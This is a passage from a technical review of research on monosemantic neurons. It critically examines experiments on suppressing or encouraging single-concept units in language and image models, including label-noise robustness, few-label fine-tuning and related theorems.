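The differences on ImageNet are tiny. The tuned Swin-B's gain of 0.1 points amounts to about 50 of the 50,000 test images. The GLUE gain is larger, but nearly four-fifths of the untuned improvement comes from two of the nine scores, those for judging whether a sentence is grammatical (52.1 to 54.5) and whether one sentence follows from another (66.4 to 68.2). Both tasks have small training sets, where results tend to vary a good deal from one run to the next. On a third small task, recognizing paraphrases, the score fell from 88.9 to 87.6. The unmodified GLUE scores also come from the original BERT publication rather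 than new training runs, so other differences in set-up may have contributed to the gain.

The version without the reversed gradient is a useful control because it is supposed to strengthen monosemantic neurons. If these neurons were hurting performance, this version should have done worse than the unmodified networks. Instead, it did slightly better than they did on GLUE and matched untuned MEmeL on the two larger Swin models. Part of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the network during training, which is known to reduce overfitting no matter which neurons are disturbed. Applying MEmeL to randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters, but Wang and colleagues compare only different ways of treating the highest-scoring ones.

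The networks also probably did not become much less monosemantic. Wang and colleagues fed the same images to Swin-B before and after a single update and compared the scores of 10,000 neurons. The average score fell by 0.013% with MEmeL and by 0.003% in ordinary training. It rose by 0.044% when they replaced the value without reversing the gradient. These directions agree with the theory, and the researchers attribute the small changes to the low learning rate. Fine-tuning went through the training images 30 times, so if each update affected only the score on its own image, the total fall with MEmeL would be about 0.4%. Updates on similar images may add up to more than that, but the measurement covers only single updates, not the finished network.

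Only one experiment, in which a network forecast rainfall from radar images, is described as repeated, and its scores are averages of three runs. The network's weighted absolute error fell from 1003.41 to 1003.25 with untuned MEmeL, a change of 0.02%, and to 998.81 with the tuned version. Wang and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall. All three tests compare the unmodified networks with the tuned version, and the best of 25 attempts will usually look good partly by luck. The ImageNet p-value is calculated from just three differences, one for each model size (0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 points), so it doesn't measure how much accuracy varies between training runs of the same model.

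### A penalty during pretraining

Wang and colleagues expected larger gains from suppressing monosemantic neurons during pretraining, when a network acquires its general abilities. They tested this in *Learning Towards Emergence* by training Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. To limit costs, they stopped at 14,300 steps, a tenth of the normal length.

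In this setting, MEmeL's reversed gradient lowered average accuracy on three tests by 16% in the smallest model, 7.3% in the middle one and 3.6% in the largest. Wang and colleagues explain that a neuron's strong response early in training is often a mistake, and in that case the reversed gradient pushes the neuron the wrong way.

Their new method, L2E, instead adds a penalty to the training objective. For each neuron whose score is in the top 2% of its layer, the penalty is log (z − z̄)², where z̄ is the neuron's mean. They apply it only in the two middle layers. Sorting millions of scores at every step would be slow, so L2E compares each score with a threshold, which rises when more than 2% of the scores exceed it and falls when fewer do. In the largest model, L2E lengthened training by 1.5%, compared with 27% for MEmeL.

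The logarithm keeps training stable, but it also makes L2E push back least on each neuron's most extreme responses. The slope of the penalty is 2/(z − z̄), so a value 10 units from the mean gets only a tenth of the push that a value 1 unit away gets.

The main tests are three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge (difficult school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and SciQ (science exams). The table gives average accuracy on the three when the model sees no worked examples first. For comparison, it includes dropout, an older technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, here 20% of them. The last column covers ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions that is not part of the average.

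| Parameters | Standard training | Dropout | L2E | L2E's effect on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 46.7% | 46.5% | 47.8% | −0.7 points |
| 410 million | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | −1.2 points |
| 2.8 billion | 56.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% | −1.8 points |

Wang and colleagues report that L2E, their method for suppressing monosemantic neurons, raised accuracy by 2.3%, 1.7% and 1.9% relative to the standard model, or about one percentage point each. At 410 million parameters, dropout did exactly as well, although it doesn't select monosemantic neurons. With five worked examples, L2E gained 4.7%, 1.3% and 1.0%, while dropout's change ranged from −0.2% to 0.4%.

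Each of these figures is a single result without an error bar, and the differences are small enough for chance to matter. In the 70-million-parameter model, L2E answered 20 more of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions correctly, 14 more of the 1,838 in PIQA and 8 more of the 1,000 in SciQ. The choice of questions alone gives each accuracy a standard error of more than a point, without counting variation between training runs. All the ARC-Challenge accuracies in the main comparison are also below the 25% or so that guessing would achieve, since most questions have four options, so a rise from 17.1% to 18.8% is hard to interpret as better reasoning.

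Stronger suppression did not have a consistent effect either. When L2E penalized the top 1%, 2% or 3% of scores, the gains were 4.1%, 2.3% and 0.5% in the smallest model, 0.2%, 1.7% and 1.2% in the middle one, and 0.4%, 1.9% and 1.3% in the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models need more suppression. Each setting was run only once, so random variation would explain the pattern about as well.

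The losses on ARC-Easy deserve more weight than their place in an appendix suggests, because the models answered 39% to 52% of these questions correctly. That is clearly better than guessing, so a change in accuracy is more likely to reflect a change in what the models know. Including ARC-Easy in the average reduces L2E's relative gains to 1.5%, 0.7% and 0.6%. Wang and colleagues propose that monosemantic neurons work like rote memory, which helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. That is possible, but the explanation relies on comparing losses on ARC-Easy with gains on a test where the models did no better than guessing.

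### The argument from scale

Wang and colleagues argue for suppression on the grounds that larger networks perform better and are less monosemantic. Even if both observations are right, it doesn't follow that making a small network less monosemantic would improve it. Larger networks also have more layers and neurons, and do more computation per word. The decline in monosemantic neurons could be a by-product of size with no effect on accuracy, or it could lower accuracy by less than these other advantages raise it.

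Redundancy could also explain why removing the French neuron does less harm in a large model, since that model may have more monosemantic neurons that detect French. Suppose a small model has one French detector and a large model has three identical ones, whose outputs it averages. Removing one detector takes away the whole signal in the small model but only a third of it in the large one.

Yan and colleagues found no consistent decline across Pythia and GPT-2 sizes, and they doubt that one can compare models of different sizes at all. Their doubt applies less to Pythia, because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order to allow such comparisons.

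The decline that Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 across six Pythia sizes comes from a more systematic test. They randomly chose 1,000 neurons per model and found which concept in a list of nine gave each neuron its highest average Monosemantic Scale. They compared the scores on inputs containing those concepts with the scores on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic fell as models grew on all three lists of concepts tested, except for an irregular result for the smallest model on programming languages.

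This is better evidence than removing one neuron, but it describes the average neuron, not the number of monosemantic ones. Suppose the smallest model, with 12,000 neurons, and the largest, with 524,000, each had 120 neurons devoted to the nine concepts. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about ten of them in the small model and usually none in the large one, so the statistic would fall even though the large model had just as many. A larger model may also have neurons for narrower concepts, such as French legal text, and these would score low against a list that contains only "French".

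### Could polysemantic neurons be doing something useful?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes a reason, besides saving space, why neurons with several meanings might improve accuracy. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing how the two relate, since being late can be fashionable for a party but a problem for a meeting. On this view, some of what looks like interference between concepts is part of the computation, and a network that lost it would handle combinations of concepts less well.

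To test the idea, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model, and added two components to help rebuild the layer's activations. One is linear and adds a correction for each active latent separately. The other multiplies pairs of latents, so it can represent an effect that occurs only when two concepts appear together. Training all the parts jointly reduced the rebuilding error from 0.275 to 0.162. Claflin then put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measured how much its next-word predictions changed from the original ones. They changed 51.9% less with both components than with the autoencoder alone.

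Almost all of that improvement can be achieved without modeling any relations between concepts. The linear component alone reduced the departure by 50.9%, and the pairwise component alone by 8.6%. Adding pairs to the linear component gained one more percentage point. Claflin accepts that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of the linear corrections by itself. Another experiment gave more direct evidence by changing the value of one latent from the pairwise component and measuring the effect on words that were formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. The effects of formality and emotion did not simply add up (p = 0.027), which is what one would expect if the latent represented their combination. But this is a modest result for one latent out of 7,500.

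A network can also compute a relation without a polysemantic neuron. For example, a neuron can have a weight of 1 for "late", a weight of 1 for "party" and a bias of −1, and output zero whenever the sum is negative. It outputs 0 for either concept alone and 1 for both together, so it responds only to being late for a party. Claflin's experiments don't test whether networks gain accuracy by using neurons that respond to each concept separately, since they measure how well one can reconstruct a finished model, not how well models with more or fewer such neurons perform.

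## Do monosemantic features protect against wrong labels?

Most of the experiments on suppressing single-concept neurons measured accuracy with correct labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that monosemantic units help when the data is faulty, and they found the largest gains when training labels were wrong. With 90% of the ImageNet-100 labels wrong, a classifier trained on NCL features identified 48.1% of test images correctly, compared with 34.5% for one trained on ordinary features.

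### Three sets of features

All the features come from ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. To get the ordinary, "polysemantic" features, the researchers pretrained the network without labels for 200 passes through the images, using SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning. During this pretraining, a small two-layer network called a projector turns ResNet-18's output into 2,048 numbers, which are the features.

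The NCL features come from the same procedure with one change. Let f(x) be the projector's output for image x, and let f₊(x) be the same output with negative values set to zero. The loss for one image is

L = −log [ exp(f₊(x)·f₊(x⁺)) / ( exp(f₊(x)·f₊(x⁺)) + (1/M) Σᵢ exp(f₊(x)·f₊(xᵢ⁻)) ) ]

Here x and x⁺ are two altered copies of one image, and the xᵢ⁻ are M other images. Ordinary contrastive learning uses f in place of f₊.

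Suppose there are two units, both copies of an image give (1, 1), and an unlike image gives (1, −1). The copies have a dot product of 2 with each other and 0 with the unlike image, so the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. The first unit adds 1 to the dot product with the unlike image, and the second unit cancels this by adding −1. NCL turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which raises that dot product to 1 and the loss to ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. The second unit can no longer cancel the first unit's contribution, so to lower the dot product the network has to make the first unit less active for one of the two images. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang and colleagues attribute the sparsity of NCL features to this absence of cancelling.

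For the third set, the researchers trained an SAE on the ordinary features and used its latents, 256 of which are active for each image. The SAE has 2,048 latents for 2,048 inputs, whereas SAEs for language models usually have more latents than inputs.

They then froze each set of features and trained a linear probe on it for 50 passes through the labelled images. Before training, each label had a fixed chance, the noise rate, of being replaced by one of the other 99, chosen at random. The test labels stayed correct.

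### Why a classifier can learn from 90% wrong labels

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images of apples. With symmetric noise at a rate of 90%, about 50 of them keep the label "apple". The other 450 are spread over 99 wrong labels, about 4.5 images each. An apple image is 11 times as likely to have the label "apple" as any other particular label (10% against 0.91%). With 100 classes, symmetric noise removes all information only at a rate of 99%, when every label is equally likely.

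Symmetric noise below that limit doesn't change which classifier is best. Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of all images, and let η be the noise rate. The share of new noisy labels that it matches is

(1 − η)a + η(1 − a)/99

At η = 0.9 this is about 0.009 + 0.091a, which rises with a. A classifier that gets 66.8% of images right matches about 7.0% of the noisy labels, and one that gets 34.5% right matches about 4.0%.

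The better classifier is hard to find with limited data. On CIFAR-100, the probe has 204,800 weights (2,048 for each of 100 classes) and learns them from 50,000 labels, about 45,000 of which are wrong. With that many weights, it can partly fit the accidental pattern of the wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy on new images. Robustness to label noise here means resistance to this overfitting.

### Results with linear probes

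The table gives test accuracy at each noise rate, in percent.

| Dataset | Features | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 54.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAE | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | NCL | 52.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | SAE | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
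| ImageNet-100 | NCL | 66.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |

On ImageNet-100, NCL does not reduce accuracy when the labels are correct, and its advantage grows steadily as label noise increases. On CIFAR-100, it loses 1.8 points with correct labels, gains two points or less at noise rates up to 60%, and gains 9.6 points at 90%. The SAE's advantage is less regular. On ImageNet-100, it is 1.9 points at 10% noise, 0.6 at 30% and 11.2 at 90%.

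Few real datasets have 90% wrong labels, so the results at low noise rates matter more in practice. In separate runs on ImageNet-100, 2% wrong labels lowered the accuracy of ordinary features from 66.8% to 65.4%. At that rate, NCL features scored 66.2% and SAE latents scored 65.9%. The gains over ordinary features are small, but they appear at every noise rate tested from 2% upwards.

The margins of error in the table are at most 0.4 points, so the larger differences are not due to chance in training the probes. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the pretraining for each run or only the probe training. If they repeated only the probe training, the margins do not include variation between pretrained networks.

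On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of NCL features rises from 52.8% with clean labels to 54.2% when 10% of the labels are wrong. Random wrong labels add no information about the images, so the probe was probably overfitting the correct labels, and the noise reduced this. A stronger penalty on large weights might therefore recover some of the accuracy that NCL loses on clean labels. It might also protect the ordinary features against noise, which would shrink NCL's gains on noisy labels.

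Features with higher semantic consistency gained more at 90% noise, with one exception. SAE latents on CIFAR-100 had the lowest consistency (3.1%) and the smallest gain (2.6 points), and NCL features on ImageNet-100 had the highest consistency (12.3%) and the largest gain (13.6 points). The exception is that SAE latents on ImageNet-100 (7.2% consistency) gained 11.2 points, while NCL features on CIFAR-100 (8.2%) gained only 9.6. These results fit the claim, but four results from two methods and two datasets cannot separate the effect of monosemanticity from that of other differences between the features.

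The paper's text does not always match its tables. The text gives NCL's gains at 90% noise as 13.7 and 9.2 points, but the table gives 13.6 and 9.6. The figures in the text match the table in the October 2024 preprint, where Zhang and colleagues reported slightly different accuracies. For NCL on ImageNet-100 at 60% noise, the main table lists 60.8% and an appendix table lists 50.5%, which is probably a misprint. These discrepancies do not affect the overall pattern.

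### Before and after the projector

Researchers normally discard the projector after contrastive pretraining and train the probe on the output of ResNet-18 itself, because those features give higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues kept the projector because NCL imposes its constraint on the projector's output. They also tested the features before the projector on ImageNet-100:

| Features before the projector | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
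|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6 | 49.3 | 33.0 | 9.7 |
| NCL | 69.5 | 50.6 | 33.7 | 9.8 |

NCL's advantage under heavy noise almost disappears when the features are taken from before the projector. The researchers explain that nothing forces these features to be monosemantic. The result supports their explanation, because the same pretrained network gives a large gain when the constraint applies to the features used.

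But the same comparison shows a larger effect that has nothing to do with monosemanticity. At 90% noise, ordinary features score 9.7% before the projector and 34.4% after it. This 24.7-point gain is nearly twice what NCL adds, yet the ordinary features after the projector are as polysemantic as the measure allows, with a semantic consistency of 1.0%. Some other property of the projector's output must explain the gain, and NCL or the SAE may strengthen that property too.

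The comparison also rules out non-negativity alone as the explanation for NCL's gain. The output of ResNet-18 is an average of ReLU outputs, so it is never negative, even after ordinary pretraining. Non-negative features can therefore still do very badly with wrong labels.

### How many latents should be active?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the SAE experiment on ImageNet-100 with different numbers of active latents out of 2,048.

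| Active latents | 0% noise | 30% noise | 60% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| 128 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| No SAE | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |

Sparser latents lower accuracy when labels are correct but raise it when label noise is heavy. At 30% noise, the two sparsest versions do worse than no SAE, although the researchers conclude that every version helps when labels are wrong. They chose 256 active latents because this lowers accuracy only slightly on clean labels and keeps almost all of the gain at 90% noise.

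Monosemanticity doesn't explain the extremes of the table well. With 1,024 active latents, the average latent fires on half of all images, so its semantic consistency cannot exceed 2%, yet accuracy at 90% noise is 4.4 points higher than without the SAE. Going from 256 to 64 active latents raises that limit from 8% to 32%, but accuracy at 90% noise hardly changes. The researchers report measured consistency only for 256 active latents, so it isn't clear how much it actually rose.

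### Which units the classifier relies on

To find out why the features help, Zhang and colleagues looked at individual classes and images after training with 90% wrong labels. Accuracy was highest for boathouses, and the unit with the largest classifier weight for that class was most active on images of boathouses. Accuracy was lowest for jeans, where the corresponding unit was most active on images from several classes.

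They then took the most active unit for each image and looked up its semantic consistency. On ImageNet-100, the average consistency was 22.5% for correctly classified images and 16.3% for misclassified ones. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 14.9% and 9.4%. They conclude that classifiers that do well under noise tend to depend on monosemantic features.

The same pattern could arise because some classes are easier to learn than others. Boathouses look much alike, while jeans appear on different people, in different poses and next to other clothes. A network would probably learn a cleaner unit for boathouses and also classify them more accurately, whether or not the labels were noisy. If monosemantic units matter more when labels are noisy, the gap in consistency between right and wrong answers should be smaller for a classifier trained on correct labels. The researchers do not report that comparison.

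### Fine-tuning with wrong labels

Fine-tuning trains the whole network, so wrong labels can damage the features as well as the classifier. Zhang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-100 with ordinary contrastive learning and compared two ways of fine-tuning it. The standard version scores class c as f(x)·w_c, where f(x) is the feature vector for input x and w_c holds the classifier's weights for that class. The non-negative version differs only in applying a ReLU to the features before the classifier, which makes the score f₊(x)·w_c.

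| Noise rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 32.7 | 15.3 |
| Non-negative | 76.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 57.6 | 46.2 | 28.3 |

At the highest noise rate, the non-negative version is 13 points more accurate. The figure these values come from shows a gain of 13.5 points at 80% noise, although the text gives the largest gain as 11.9. The gain stays between four and just over five points from 30% to 70% noise and then jumps, so it doesn't keep growing with the noise, contrary to the text. The values have no margins of error.

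These results answer the objection that the gains in the probe experiments might exist only for frozen features. Consistency also differs greatly, at 3.4% against 20.6% when a fifth of the labels are wrong. But the description places the classifier directly after ResNet-18, whose output is never negative, so the added ReLU would change nothing there. The ReLU presumably acts on the projector's output instead, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

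### Noise-robust losses and independent tests

Some existing methods for training on wrong labels correct suspicious labels, some give them less weight, and others change the loss. Zhang and colleagues compared their approach with one of these, symmetric cross-entropy, which changes the loss.

Ordinary cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a wrong label that the classifier rightly considers impossible has a very strong pull. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a term proportional to 1 − p, which cannot grow without limit. With 100 classes and 90% symmetric noise, the average of 1 − p over the possible labels is

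0.9 + 0.091 × (1 − q)

where q is the probability given to the correct class. The noise adds a constant and shrinks the rest, so the same predictions minimize this term with and without noise.

On ImageNet-100 with 95% wrong labels, the robust loss and the monosemantic features each improved accuracy, and the two together did better than either alone. This result supports the researchers' view that the two approaches are complementary. But the comparison covers only one robust loss at one extreme noise rate and includes no method that corrects or reweights labels, so it does not show that monosemantic features compete with the best existing methods.

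Sparsity in the network's output can also help against wrong labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels via Sparse Regularization* (2021) describes a penalty that pushes the classifier's output towards a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the others. On MNIST with 80% symmetric noise, adding the penalty made three losses, including ordinary cross-entropy, much more tolerant of wrong labels. The method does not constrain what individual features respond to.

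Another group, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), partly replicated the findings on image features in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*. They trained both ordinary and non-negative contrastive networks themselves. On ImageNet-100, semantic consistency was 1.0% for ordinary features and 14.9% for NCL, and probe accuracy on correct labels was 68.3% and 69.6%. These accuracies are close to those that Zhang and colleagues found before the projector. The results support the claims that NCL raises consistency and need not reduce clean accuracy, but the main experiments don't involve wrong labels.

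Cui and colleagues also present BayesNCL, a method that learns to switch off features that many unrelated images share, such as a blue sky. It raises consistency on ImageNet-100 to 36.1%, with 70.4% accuracy. Comparing BayesNCL with NCL would directly test whether monosemanticity protects against wrong labels. If it does, BayesNCL features should withstand them better than NCL features do.

No independent group appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' label-noise experiments on images, though they have published code with commands for pretraining and for probing and fine-tuning with noisy labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They flipped up to half of the labels in 113 two-way classification tasks and found no average gain from SAE latents over the model's own activations.

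Zhang and colleagues claimed general gains in model performance in the preprint's abstract, but limited the claim to "robustness-related tasks" in the conference version.

### The toy model

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial task, naming the strongest of 40 concepts from 20 dimensions. Each concept's strength is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Polysemantic features score higher when the labels are correct (0.58 versus 0.50), but monosemantic features score higher when 90% of the labels are wrong (0.31 versus 0.26).

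With 40 classes, the correct label occurs 10% of the time and each wrong label 2.3%, so the noise again leaves the best classifier unchanged. The polysemantic features should then regain their lead if there are enough training samples. The result depends on how much data the classifier had, but the researchers don't report the number of samples or how much the accuracy varied between runs.

It is also unclear how the two kinds of features arose. The network is trained to reconstruct x, a vector of 40 concept strengths, by computing WᵀWx, where W has 20 rows. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in networks with a ReLU and concepts that were usually absent, whereas this network is linear and each concept is present 80% of the time.

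If all concepts count equally, training to rebuild x should not produce the monosemantic features. (This calculation is not in the paper.) A network that keeps 20 concepts and outputs zero for the others has an average squared error of 20 × 0.8/3, or 5.33. The best linear network reduces the error to 2.13 by using one of its 20 directions for the average strength of all 40 concepts, which mixes every concept with every other. Something else must have produced the monosemantic version, perhaps unequal weights on the concepts or a matrix set by hand. Without knowing what it was, we can't tell whether the two versions differ only in how they combine concepts.

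### The two theorems

For a mathematical explanation, Zhang and colleagues reduced the model to two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. The label is 1 if x₁ is greater than x₂, and 0 otherwise. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic feature is x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a feature separates the two labels by

J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁)

where Δμ is the distance between the feature's average values for the two labels, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations within each label.

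According to their first theorem, when the labels are correct, the polysemantic feature x₁ − x₂ has a higher J than the monosemantic feature x₁ (10.16 against 6.20). According to the second, label noise lowers J proportionally more for x₁ − x₂ than for x₁, and x₁ has the higher J once at least 25% of the labels are wrong. They take this to mean that the monosemantic feature is then easier to classify.

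In the proof of the second theorem, two formulas average over correct and wrong labels with weights that mistakenly add up to slightly more than 1. With the right weights, the two values of J cross at a noise rate of about 24%, so the theorem as stated is still true.

The interpretation is a bigger problem, as a check using only the paper's definitions reveals. This check is not part of the paper. J depends on the scale of the feature. Doubling a feature doubles Δμ but multiplies σ₀σ₁ by four, so J halves, although the feature separates the labels exactly as well as before. The variance of x₁ − x₂ is twice that of x₁. Dividing x₁ − x₂ by √2 makes the variances equal and raises its J by a factor of √2, and then it has the higher J at every noise rate below 50%. Taking the square root of σ₀σ₁ gives a measure that doesn't depend on scale:

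| Wrong labels | J, x₁ | J, x₁ − x₂ | Δμ/√(σ₀σ₁), x₁ | Δμ/√(σ₀σ₁), x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.20 | 10.16 | 1.59 | 2.76 |
| 25% | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Comparing accuracy leads to the same conclusion. The label is the sign of x₁ − x₂, so a classifier that thresholds this difference at zero is always right. With x₁ alone, the best rule is to answer 1 whenever x₁ exceeds 0.375, which is right 77% of the time. Label noise below 50% doesn't change either threshold. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the perfect classifier matches 60% of them and the best classifier on x₁ matches about 55%, so the polysemantic feature still gives higher accuracy on the noisy labels.

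The part of the second theorem about proportions holds at any scale, but it is not specific to monosemanticity. When wrong labels mix the two groups, the variance within each group grows with the squared distance between their averages, so a feature that separates the groups better loses a larger proportion of its J. A feature equal to the correct label loses the most, because its J is infinite with correct labels and finite with any noise, even though no feature could be better for the task.

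The theorems also assume that the classifier learns from the whole distribution of noisy data, which amounts to having unlimited examples. In the image experiments, accuracy fell because the probes overfitted a limited number of wrong labels, which the theorems don't model. Explaining the measured gains would require showing that a classifier needs fewer noisy examples to learn from monosemantic features than from polysemantic ones.

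## Do specialized neurons help a network learn from few examples?

A classifier can overfit when it has few labels, even if they are all correct, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether monosemantic features help a network learn from fewer labelled images.

### Fine-tuning on part of ImageNet-100

This experiment used the same pretrained network and the same two fine-tuning methods as the experiment with wrong labels, but with correct labels and only part of the training set. Validation accuracy is accuracy on images that the network did not train on.

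| Share of training images | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy, standard | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Training accuracy, non-negative | 83.6 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Validation accuracy, standard | 49.2 | 60.8 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| Validation accuracy, non-negative | 52.9 | 62.8 | 73.9 | 76.1 |

The non-negative version does better on new images at every size. It leads by 3.7 points with 10% of the images (the paper's text gives 3.9) and by 0.5 points with all of them. The values have no margins of error, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

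"Few-shot" usually refers to a handful of examples per class. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, so 10% is about 130. Pretraining had also used the ImageNet-100 images without their labels. The experiment therefore measures how well the network learns from fewer labels, not fewer images.

The table allows a rough estimate of how many labels the non-negative version saves. Going from 10% to 20% of the images raises the accuracy of standard fine-tuning by 11.6 points, so the non-negative version's 3.7-point gain at 10% is equivalent to having about 25% more labelled images. Going from 50% to 100% raises accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the 1.7-point gain at 50% is equivalent to having about 40% more. The researchers state that the advantage grows as the training set shrinks, which is true in percentage points but not for the proportion of labels saved.

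Any successful regularizer produces lower training accuracy and higher validation accuracy. A regularizer is anything that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. It cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data, but it improves predictions on new data if the patterns it suppresses are mostly accidental.

The same thing happens in a problem with no network. Suppose a quantity has a true value of 1, and someone estimates it from four measurements whose random errors have a variance of 4. The average of the measurements fits them best, with a mean squared error of 3.0 on those four and 5.0 on a new measurement. Halving the average, which is a form of regularization, raises the error on the four measurements to 3.5 but lowers the error on a new one to 4.5. With 40 measurements, the best choice is to shrink the average by about 9%, which lowers the error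 on a new measurement only from 4.10 to 4.09. As in the table, the regularized estimate fits the training data worse and new data better, and it helps most when data is scarce.

Zhang and colleagues describe monosemantic fine-tuning as "an effective regularizer". Their results support that description, but they don't show that the regularization works because units have single meanings.

The training accuracies also suggest that the networks had not finished learning. Training accuracy normally falls as the training set grows, because there is more to memorize, but here it rises. A likely reason is that fine-tuning lasted 100 passes through the images, so a network with a tenth of the images received about a tenth as many updates. The non-negative version may simply learn more slowly, which could limit overfitting in the same way as stopping training early. Comparing the two versions at equal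 training accuracy would help test this explanation.

### Neurons that specialize without being forced to

In image classification, it is hard to say which units a network ought to have. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) instead uses artificial data for which specialized neurons are clearly useful. The data falls into clusters, and the answer depends on a different aspect of the input in each cluster. For example, the price of a flat might depend mainly on which floor it is on, and the price of a farm mainly on its acreage. To predict the price, a network must recognize the type of property and then use the right variable.

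Each cluster c has a mean μ_c, which identifies it, and a predictive direction v_c, which determines the answer. An input x from cluster c varies randomly around μ_c, and its answer is

y = g_c(v_c · x) + noise

where g_c is a curve such as a sine or a cubic. In the main experiment there are 25 clusters and 60 input coordinates. For cluster 1, coordinate 1 is close to 1, while coordinates 2 to 25 are close to 0. The answer depends only on coordinate 26. For cluster 2, coordinate 2 is close to 1 and the answer depends on coordinate 27, and so on. The last ten coordinates are irrelevant. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples, without telling them which cluster an example came from.

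A single ordinary neuron can both recognize a cluster and help predict its answer. Take a neuron that computes

h = ReLU(5x₁ + x₂₆ − 5)

In cluster 1, x₁ is about 1, so the neuron outputs roughly ReLU(x₂₆), which varies with the coordinate that matters. In every other cluster, x₁ is about 0, so the neuron outputs roughly ReLU(x₂₆ − 5), which is almost always zero because x₂₆ has a standard deviation of 1. The network can add up several such neurons with different biases to approximate the curve for cluster 1 without affecting its predictions elsewhere.

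Abedsoltan and colleagues measure two properties of each neuron. The specialization score is the share of the length of its weight vector w that lies in the plane of one cluster's mean and predictive direction:

S = √((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / ‖w‖

They take the cluster with the highest score and call the neuron specialized if S is at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score M is the neuron's average squared activation on its own cluster, divided by the sum of its average squared activations on all the clusters. M is 0.04 for a neuron that responds equally to 25 clusters and 1 for a neuron that responds only to its own cluster.

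A neuron can be specialized without being monosemantic. The example neuron above scores 1 for specialization and almost exactly 1 for monosemanticity. Changing its weights and bias to give ReLU(x₁ + x₂₆) leaves its specialization score at 1, but the neuron then fires on about half of the inputs from every other cluster, and M falls to about 0.14.

The researchers compared four activation functions. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated: each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. One sum can then detect the cluster while the other supplies the value. The table covers only active neurons, defined as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance, which is calculated from the weights. M is an average over the active neurons that are specialized. The second experiment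 has 50 clusters, whose means and predictive directions overlap.

| Activation | Specialized, 25 clusters | M | Test error | Specialized, 50 clusters | M | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 0.65 | 0.054 | 22.2% | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| GELU | 77.7% | 0.44 | 0.023 | 74.6% | 0.66 | 0.027 |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 0.945 | 0.012 | 75.3% | 0.985 | 0.011 |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 0.67 | 0.005 | 39.9% | 0.66 | 0.004 |

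Chance does not explain this much specialization. When the researchers randomized the directions of the weights but preserved how much weight each neuron gave to the coordinates for means and to those for predictive directions, almost no neurons reached the threshold.

The single-cluster neurons also arose without anything in training that rewarded them. Training minimized squared error, in some cases with a slight penalty on large weights, whereas NCL and SAEs impose sparsity. The result does not contradict Bricken and colleagues' argument that training can favour polysemantic neurons, because that argument depends on the cross-entropy loss.

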